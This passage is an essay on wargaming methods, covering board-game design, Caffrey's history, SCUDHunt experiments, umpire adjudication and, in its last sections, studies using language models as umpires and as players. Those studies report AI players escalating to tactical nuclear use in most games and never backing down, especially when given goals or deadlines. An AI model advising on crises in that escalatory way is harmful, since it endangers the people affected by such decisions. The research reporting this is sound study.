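The central rule in *Hell's Gate* (Sabin, 2013) concerns supply. Every unit controls the six hexes around it. A supply line cannot pass through a hex that the enemy controls unless a friendly unit is there, and units without supply move slowly and fight badly. A few tank units, spaced apart, can therefore cut off a much larger force, but they can also be cut off themselves. In one example from the rules, a Soviet player has raced west without destroying a trapped German unit, which now blocks a supply hex and leaves four Soviet units stranded. The Soviet player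 has to keep choosing between advancing further and destroying the German units left behind.

Terrain matters through simple arithmetic. Tanks count triple when they attack into open ground and double when they attack into woods. A tank unit worth 3 attacks a defender worth 3 at odds of 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, in the open. In woods the odds are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, before a further reduction for cover. Other rules build in more specific claims about the battle:

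| Rule | Implied claim | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can weaken one of its own full-strength units, a tank unit if possible, to inflict heavier losses | Commanders could pay for a quick breakthrough in tanks | Break through now, or save tanks for the counter-attack |
| Five or more units defending one hex suffer the heavier losses automatically | A crowded pocket is an easy target | Pack the trapped troops together, or spread them thinly |
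| The German 24th Panzer Division joins only if Soviet units reach the western edge of the map | A deep advance would have drawn in a division needed elsewhere | Press on, or stop short |

The retreat rule has drawn the most criticism. Defenders can usually fall back instead of taking their last loss, although they then miss their next chance to move or attack. There Will Be Games' *Hell's Gate Review* calls this hugely unrealistic, because real commanders could rarely choose whether their troops held or ran. The rule also makes the Soviet ring almost impossible to break after the first few turns, so the German player has little to do, and a special last-turn rule is needed to let trapped units escape. The reviewer still thinks the game teaches encirclement very well. But it is a poor guide to whether the German relief force could have broken through at Korsun, because the retreat rule affects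 the result so strongly.

### Learning by designing

Sabin designed *Hell's Gate* in much the way he wants students to work. He played other people's games about Korsun, found faults in them and changed their rules. As he read more of the history, he decided to start from scratch. The design took about three months, on and off, with many test games. He later used the game in class, with six games running at once and four or five students in each.

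A designer has to decide why moves have the effects they do, while a player needs to find a good move. A student can write in an essay that the Germans reacted slowly without saying more, but to design a game the student has to decide which units were slow and for how long, and then watch players exploit the answer. If the test games keep ending differently from the real battle, the student has to work out whether a rule is wrong or the real result was luck. Sabin argues that designing and playing can raise questions that even the designer had not thought of, and he considers this the most important thing games offer research.

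The evidence for all this is mainly Sabin's own experience. The Times Higher Education reviewer, who had taken part in professional wargames in the US Army, thought the classes sounded lively but wanted hard data on what students learned. The reviewer also found no serious treatment of validation, or checking a model against reality. This gap matters because a student can build a consistent game on a mistaken view of a war and come away more convinced of that view.

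### Caffrey's cycle and his generations of games

Matthew Caffrey, a retired Air Force Reserve colonel who taught wargaming at the Air Command and Staff College, is more interested in what institutions gain from games over many years. The first half of his *On Wargaming* (2019) is a history from ancient times to 2016. The second half, on application, covers types of game, their uses, and advice for participants, practitioners and leaders.

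The idea behind this plan goes back to 1994. The college's commandant, John Warden, who wins in Perla's InfoChess story, wanted it to produce air campaign planners. At a meeting, the faculty discussed why these planners needed so much history and theory. Caffrey (2008), in *The History of Wargaming*, recalls answering with what he now calls the strategy cycle. History shows planners what has worked and what has failed. Nobody can learn all of it, so theory condenses it, and people need enough history to judge whether a theory is sound. When an organisation adopts a theory, it becomes doctrine. Planners apply the doctrine to a particular case, and if somebody carries out the plan, the result becomes new history.

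Most plans are never carried out, so in a second version of the diagram Caffrey replaces execution with a wargame. A force can then learn from a plan without fighting a war. Perla's cycle of research uses several tools to study one question, whereas Caffrey's cycle describes how an armed force revises its ideas over time.

False results can enter doctrine by the same route. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, gives the example of the US Army's Louisiana manoeuvres before it entered the Second World War. The head of the tank-destroyer programme wrote the guide that umpires used to judge how well these weapons worked. It overstated their power, the manoeuvres seemed to confirm it, and commanders used them too aggressively in early battles. (Perla would call the manoeuvres an exercise. Caffrey counts an exercise as a wargame if it has a thinking opponent.)

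Caffrey also divides wargames into generations. The first consists of abstract games of strategy such as chess. The second began in Prussia in 1811, when Baron von Reisswitz designed a game with model terrain, dice and an umpire who told players only what they would know in the field. His son adapted it to maps in 1824. Second-generation games simulate tactics and the clash of forces. In *Third Generation Wargaming*, Caffrey calls for games that keep all this and add "third wave effects". In his essay of 2000, he repeatedly criticises older games for ignoring the political and psychological consequences of fighting, which suggests that these are the effects he wants to add.

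Caffrey's generations are a better guide to what wargames contain than to when people played them. He himself reports that the German defence ministry ran games with diplomats, industrialists and journalists between the world wars, until Hitler stopped them.

### Rank, ammunition and Midway

Caffrey uses the German army before 1914 to show how rank can distort a game. Kaiser Wilhelm II joined every staff ride, a planning trip that ended in a map game. He would announce his idea of the perfect plan before anyone else spoke, and everyone wanted to be on his side. In 1905 the officers played Count Alfred von Schlieffen's plan to attack France through Belgium and Holland. Almost all of them joined the Kaiser's team, leaving two first lieutenants to play all the opposing armies. In the game, the French army collapsed before the British could help. The Kaiser was pleased, though the game had hardly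 tested the plan.

Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, the next chief of the General Staff, persuaded the Kaiser to stop interfering. He also added supply and machine guns to the games, and his staff estimated the guns' effects from the Russo-Japanese War. When officers played the plan again, the two armies with the farthest to march ran out of ammunition two days before the end of the campaign. Germany then formed two motorised battalions to carry ammunition.

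The improved games still left out politics, and Caffrey thinks this omission ruined Germany, because invading Belgium brought Britain into the war. But by his own account, the 1905 players already had Britain as an enemy and assumed it would arrive too late, so their larger omission was what would happen if France did not fall quickly.

Caffrey's account of Midway shows rank and wishful thinking working together. When Japanese officers wargamed the operation in 1942, American aircraft sank two of their carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki overruled the umpires and put the ships back, and the Japanese side went on to capture the island. (Caffrey calls him the commander of the carrier force, but he was chief of staff of the Combined Fleet.) Weeks later, in the actual battle, the Americans sank the same two carriers and two more. Putting ships back is reasonable if players want to rehearse the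 rest of an operation, but it becomes dangerous when planners also ignore the warning that the ships could be lost.

Caffrey lists five things that make games less useful:

- Senior officers influence the result.
- A side in the real war follows a different strategy from the one in the game.
- The model leaves out something decisive.
- The critical moment comes after play has ended.
- Something very improbable happens.

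The German game about invading the Soviet Union suffered from at least two of these. By early November in the game, Germany had destroyed 240 Soviet divisions and only 60 remained. By the same date in the real 1941 campaign, Germany had destroyed 248, but the Soviets still had 220 because they had raised new ones. The game assumed a total of 300 Soviet divisions, when there were really at least 468. Play also stopped before winter, for which the German army was badly unprepared.

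Caffrey's model for leaders is the elder Moltke. Moltke asked the most junior officer for a plan first, so that nobody would simply agree with a superior. He then split his best officers between the two sides and had local troops march part of the route to check the timings. In *Wargaming for Defense Practitioners* (2013), Caffrey lists spotting inappropriate uses of wargames among the things an expert contributes.

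Caffrey is expanding the book into two volumes. In *On Wargaming, Second Edition*, Caffrey (2025) reported that the volume on application was on sale and the history was still to come. The history will add the Royal Navy's convoy games, corrections on Japan and a chapter on wargaming since the invasion of Ukraine. He has asked other wargamers to send him their stories.

### Do armies that wargame win?

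Caffrey wants this history to count as evidence. Since nobody can experiment with whole wars, he looks for "natural experiments" in the past, and he concludes that wargaming is an advantage. He includes plenty of failures, which makes his case better than a list of triumphs, but his sample is still selected. People remember games that came before famous victories and disasters and forget the ones that made no difference. Asking wargamers for their stories probably won't turn up many of those forgotten games.

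The winners may also have won for other reasons. Caffrey describes Prussia's opponents as usually its equals in technology, but in 1866 Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles and the Austrians had slower muzzle-loaders. In the Second World War, Germany lost and the US Army won, although Caffrey considers Germany's interwar games the most sophisticated of any period and the US Army's very poor. His explanation is that Hitler ended the strategic games and then made bad strategic decisions. That may be true, but no result could count against wargaming if victories are taken as evidence for it and defeats only as evidence that someone did it badly.

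Air combat over Vietnam comes closer to a natural experiment. Caffrey reports that the US Navy's ratio of kills to losses improved significantly after it set up its Top Gun school, where pilots fought instructors who imitated enemy aircraft and tactics. The Air Force, fighting the same enemy, was slower to make similar changes. This is good evidence for practising against a realistic opponent, but much weaker evidence for games played on a map, because the pilots were flying real aircraft.

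In a 2020 article in *Simulation & Gaming*, the History of Wargaming Project found major errors in many past professional games but still judged them valuable. Both can be true, because players can get useful practice from a game whose forecast is wrong. But it is much easier to show in hindsight that a forecast was wrong than to show what planners would have done without the game.

For Perla, that value comes mainly from playing, which gives people synthetic experience. Sabin also values playing but puts unusual weight on designing games. His claim would be the easiest of the three to test, by comparing students who design a game about a war with students who write an essay on it. Caffrey emphasizes an institution's repeated use of games, which he thinks can improve its doctrine and plans. Testing that would mean comparing armed forces over decades.

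One of Caffrey's stories shows that a game can have some of these benefits without the others. In 1929 George Kenney, a captain teaching at the Air Corps Tactical School, designed a game about air, sea and land warfare that included maintenance, supply and building airfields. Students complained that it was hard to play but rated it much higher by the time they graduated. When Kenney left in 1932, no colleague would take over such a cumbersome game, and the school lost it. Kenney went on to command General Douglas MacArthur's air forces in the Southwest Pacific, where the campaign depended heavily on supply and new airfields, and if the game helped there, it probably helped him most because he had designed it.

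## 2002 to 2026: experiments, disputes and computer-supported games

Researchers need a game they can play many times under controlled conditions to test anything about wargames statistically. CNA designed one, SCUDHunt, in 2000 for research on teamwork. It resembles Battleship, except that four players work together online to find three missile launchers hidden on a 25-square grid. Each player controls different sensors, such as a satellite that searches a whole column or an unmanned aircraft that can search only along one edge of the grid. The sensors miss some launchers and report others that are not there, so players have to compare what they find. Each player then separately names the squares most likely to hold launchers. Researchers score the team on its accuracy and on how much the players' answers overlap, which they call shared situational awareness.

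In spring 2002 the Naval War College used SCUDHunt to compare three ways of commanding a team. Under command by direction, a fifth player told the other four where to send their sensors each turn. Under command by plan, the control team issued a plan with options and left the players some freedom in carrying it out. Under command by influence, the players knew only the mission and coordinated among themselves. The college paired each style with two ways of displaying information, making six conditions. Six teams of four played once under each condition, in an order set by a Latin square, so that each condition came first for one team, second for another and so on.

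The order mattered, because teams scored higher on shared awareness in their last three games than in their first three (p = .018). Command by direction did best on both accuracy (p = .006) and shared awareness (p = .06). If command style made no difference, chance alone would produce an accuracy gap this large about six times in a thousand. The shared awareness result falls just short of the usual threshold of .05, although Perla and colleagues call both results significant. They could not validly compare the displays because of problems in running the experiment.

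Teams using the winning style had the advantage of an extra person. SCUDHunt also suits a single commander. There are only 2,300 ways to place three launchers on 25 squares, the launchers never move, and no enemy player is trying to hide them. One person can keep track of a search like that, but probably not of a real campaign.

The SCUDHunt experiment's many p-values can be reconciled with Perla's warning in the 1980s against using games as a source of numbers. He was warning about figures that come from a game's models, such as ships sunk, whereas SCUDHunt's scores measure what the players did. A model of the sensors would not have shown how players used the information. For instance, observers noticed that players relied on their own sensors and played down their teammates' reports, even when those reports confirmed their own.

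Perla and colleagues also limit the claim to simple games. They call SCUDHunt a distillation, a game that reduces a real problem to a few elements. They place it between abstract games like chess and large simulations like the Global War Games, which are almost impossible to repeat. But a distillation leaves out most of what Perla and McGrady think changes players, such as a demanding role and a story. The teams improved over six games, but nobody tested whether they were better at a different task or a year later.

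### Rubel on what a game can show

Robert Rubel, a former naval aviator who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, accepted SCUDHunt's statistics as valid. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), he points out that when a staff commands imaginary ships, only the ships are simulated. The staff really do send orders, misread reports and lose track of units, so researchers can treat their behaviour as experimental data, but what happens to the ships is a different kind of evidence.

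Rubel explains the difference using a 1991 dissertation by John Hanley, which sorts problems by what is uncertain about them. In some problems the odds are known, as with dice, while in others the uncertainty is what an opponent will choose. In the hardest problems, nobody is sure which factors matter, and Rubel thinks war is mostly like this. A game about such a problem can therefore produce only "indicative" knowledge. It can point to possible causes and effects, but somebody has to judge whether they would hold in a real war.

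Some lessons are firmer because accepting them doesn't require judging the game's realism. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. This was also true outside the game.

Like Perla and Barrett, Rubel would study a game as a historian studies a campaign, but he first asks how the umpires reached their results. If they followed sound, fixed rules, an analyst can work back from the outcome to its causes. In a freely assessed game, the umpires may decide what situation the sponsor needs next and then invent the battles that lead to it. Such a game can still expose a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show who would win. Rubel imagines two games in which the same type of ship keeps sinking. The umpires in the first assessed its defences carefully, while those in the second sank it to see how the players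 would handle the loss, so the second game is not evidence that the ship is vulnerable.

His real example is Global 2000, a Naval War College game whose official report praised the speed of command that computer networks made possible. Rubel watched the play and disagreed. A small cell had stood in for the national leadership, and the game's directors had pressed it to decide quickly, which removed one of the main things that might slow a real government.

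Rubel is also more suspicious of dice than Perla is. In a student game, a small fleet crippled a larger one by hitting on five rolls in a row, each with a 20% chance. The probability of that is about 3 in 10,000. Rubel accepts dice for things that really are random, such as whether a radar detects a ship, but objects when designers use them to stand in for everything they have left out, which can let unlikely rolls decide a game that will be played only once.

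Rubel defends the Japanese umpires at the Midway game on the same grounds. In his account, they returned one carrier to play because the dice had given a hit to a kind of bomber that rarely hit ships. The planners made a worse mistake when they ignored a question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. Rubel calls such unwelcome hints "whispers" and thinks they are often the most valuable thing a game produces.

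Rubel defends the umpires, but an umpire who may cancel improbable results can also cancel unwelcome ones by calling them improbable. To prevent this, he proposes giving the analysis to people with no stake in the answer and protecting them from being fired for what they find.

### The dispute over analytical wargaming

Rubel wanted wargamers to form a profession with common standards. Thirteen years later, Jon Compton, a senior analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, thought many of them still had none. In *The Obstacles on the Road to Better Analytical Wargaming*, published in War on the Rocks, he complains of million-dollar games that produced findings such as "Cyber will be very important in future warfights". Many were BOGSATs, wargamers' shorthand for a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Participants went home enthusiastic, but when pressed they could not name an insight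 that most of them had not already had.

Compton's alternative is analytical wargaming, which he describes from his work inside the Pentagon. In a six-month study, a team might build as many as five different games with strict rules and play 20 to 30 times, with few outside players. Other analysts ran computer models to check the games' assumptions. The team took "analytical ownership", meaning it had to explain why the results occurred, whereas a traditional provider would only report what happened. Compton writes that these studies affected war plans and weapons purchases, but he names none of them.

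Thirty games are a great improvement on one, but counting their results doesn't settle much. Spread over five designs, they come to about six games each. Even if a team played a single design 25 times and one side won 15, that side's true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The method's credibility has to come from the explanations and the outside checks, and Compton largely bases his argument on those.

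Perla and colleagues replied that Compton had described the cycle of research, which Perla had been recommending for decades, but they disagreed with Compton about who should run it. A contractor cannot order a fleet to hold an exercise and can study only what a sponsor pays for, so they thought the Defense Department should take the ownership that Compton demanded. They also disliked the phrase "analytical wargaming" because it implied that games should meet the standards of systems analysis. Those standards come from economics and the physical sciences, and Perla and colleagues considered them too narrow to capture everything a game is good for.

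Phillip Pournelle, a retired naval officer, took a position between the two. In *Can the Cycle of Research Save American Military Strategy?* (2019), he largely agreed with Compton but found the criticism too sweeping, since some wargamers were already working on reform and others only taught. He traced the problem to leaders who stopped supporting the cycle of research after the Cold War. By 2019 the Pentagon was analysing its forces only after the budget process had chosen them. Pournelle wanted the services to share a set of scenarios, which Perla and colleagues feared would become "just another bureaucratic box to check".

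Perla and colleagues have the better argument on responsibility, because Compton's own example succeeded under government leadership. Their argument on standards is weaker. They concede that bad wargames exist and urge practitioners to criticise them, but they do not say what a sponsor should use in place of the standards they reject. A sponsor could start with Rubel's questions about how the umpires decided and whether the players were behaving as they would in a real war.

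### Evidence from classrooms

In *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning*, Perla (2022) extended the scheme to military education as a "cycle of learning", in which students use games to apply what they have been taught.

Evidence that students learn from games has grown slowly. When CNA looked into the subject for a naval intelligence school in the early 2000s, it found little scientific work on games in training. Perla and colleagues report that the limited solid evidence suggested games increased motivation and helped students remember lessons. Bennerstedt and Sjöblom (2026), in *Educational Wargaming in Higher Education*, searched for empirical studies published between 2014 and 2024 and reviewed fifteen. Many reported benefits, including more engagement, better decision-making and a firmer grasp of concepts. But the studies often used limited measures of learning that were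 hard to compare, and Bennerstedt and Sjöblom found too little work that followed students over time.

That last gap matters most for Perla's theory, because synthetic experience is supposed to help in a crisis that may come years after the game. A questionnaire at the end of a course cannot show whether it will. Engagement is not good evidence of this either, as Compton's enthusiastic participants showed.

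### Global 21 and computer adjudication

The Naval War College's largest game so far, Global 21 (2026), had more than 700 participants and ran for nine days of 20 hours each. It relied on computer models to a degree that changed how people played. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe two of the tools. Virtual Wizard simulated how forces found and tracked some of the ships. MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force, searched the records of play for findings, which the college compared with those of its human analysts. (The article calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".)

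The models did not fit easily into the pause for adjudication between moves, which usually lasts overnight. They took time to run, staff had to check the results and turn them into something players could use, and some models needed a human decision before they could continue. The college therefore had a few players serve as watch officers, who made tactical decisions during adjudication. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk warn that designers may be tempted to set the length of a turn by how long a model takes to run. The AI tools could have difficulty identifying which of the players' many decisions had mattered.

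If the players have to wait for the model, or make only the decisions it needs as input, the game becomes more like the computer simulations that Perla complained about in 1990. A more detailed model may still be justified when the question depends on that detail, for example whether a fleet could find a particular ship in time.

AI can also take the umpire's place. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested this on 378 actions from nine games with scripted players, using Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. Each action succeeded or failed on the roll of a 20-sided die, and Epstein kept the rolls fixed while changing how the judge set the number needed to succeed. When a judge could adjust a number from the rulebook, running the same judge again changed 3–6% of the outcomes. When the judge set the number freely, 14–16% changed. The total number of successes can stay similar even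 when many individual outcomes change. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes moved by only 8, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other.

Epstein does not consider the test bed a professional wargame. The experiment also measures consistency, not accuracy, and a rulebook can be consistently wrong. Even so, it quantifies Rubel's distinction between rigid and free assessment. Nobody has run the same test on human umpires, who might be less consistent than the AI.

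### Games played by language models

The most ambitious use of AI replaces the players with language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models, now long outdated, in the same crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated discussions were much less convincing. Players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they did.

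The experiment had two moves, and a team's choices in the first did not affect the second. In the story, the president used a new AI weapon and it killed Chinese militiamen, whatever the players had advised. The fixed story made the teams easy to compare, but it also means that even the human version falls short of Perla's definition, which requires players' decisions to affect events.

Later studies let the models affect each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose from actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model gave in or withdrew.

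League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results but did not get them at first. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they had AI players lead two nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. In the first version of the game, they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side, Red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still found ways to avoid war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

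This suggests that the escalation may come from the goals set in a game. Payne's games offer some support, since one model that was passive in open-ended scenarios became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat by a deadline. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in having no set goals and no menu, and they admit that they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one unchanging model, varying the two features separately.

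AI players can easily repeat a game many times, so Perla's worry about drawing conclusions from a single game would no longer apply. Repetition does not remove a shared bias, however. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In a set of Napoleonic games, their AI players had France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation, apparently because the models were repeating history.

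People disagree about whether games between AI models count as wargaming. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call this a "category error", because wargames exist to study human judgement and a game between models provides data only about models. They would use AI to write scenarios, assist umpires and sort through notes. League and Dawson reply that governments will increasingly make decisions with AI, so the behaviour of models is worth studying. They would widen the definition of wargaming to cover any decision-maker.

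The wording of Perla's definition would allow models as players, since it mentions players and decisions but not human beings. But Perla insisted on human players, and Rubel agreed, so in Perla's sense League and Dawson ran simulations. The label matters less than what people infer from the results. Such runs can show how a particular model responds to a particular crisis, which is useful to know if a president might one day ask it for advice. But they don't show what the president would do with that advice, and nobody gains synthetic experience from them.

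Games that mix people and AI are easier to classify. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that in November 2025 defence attachés from NATO countries played a crisis game that tested AI as the adversary. Such a game fits Perla's definition, as even a solitaire game does. The attachés had an opponent that could respond to them, and they had to live with the consequences of their decisions.
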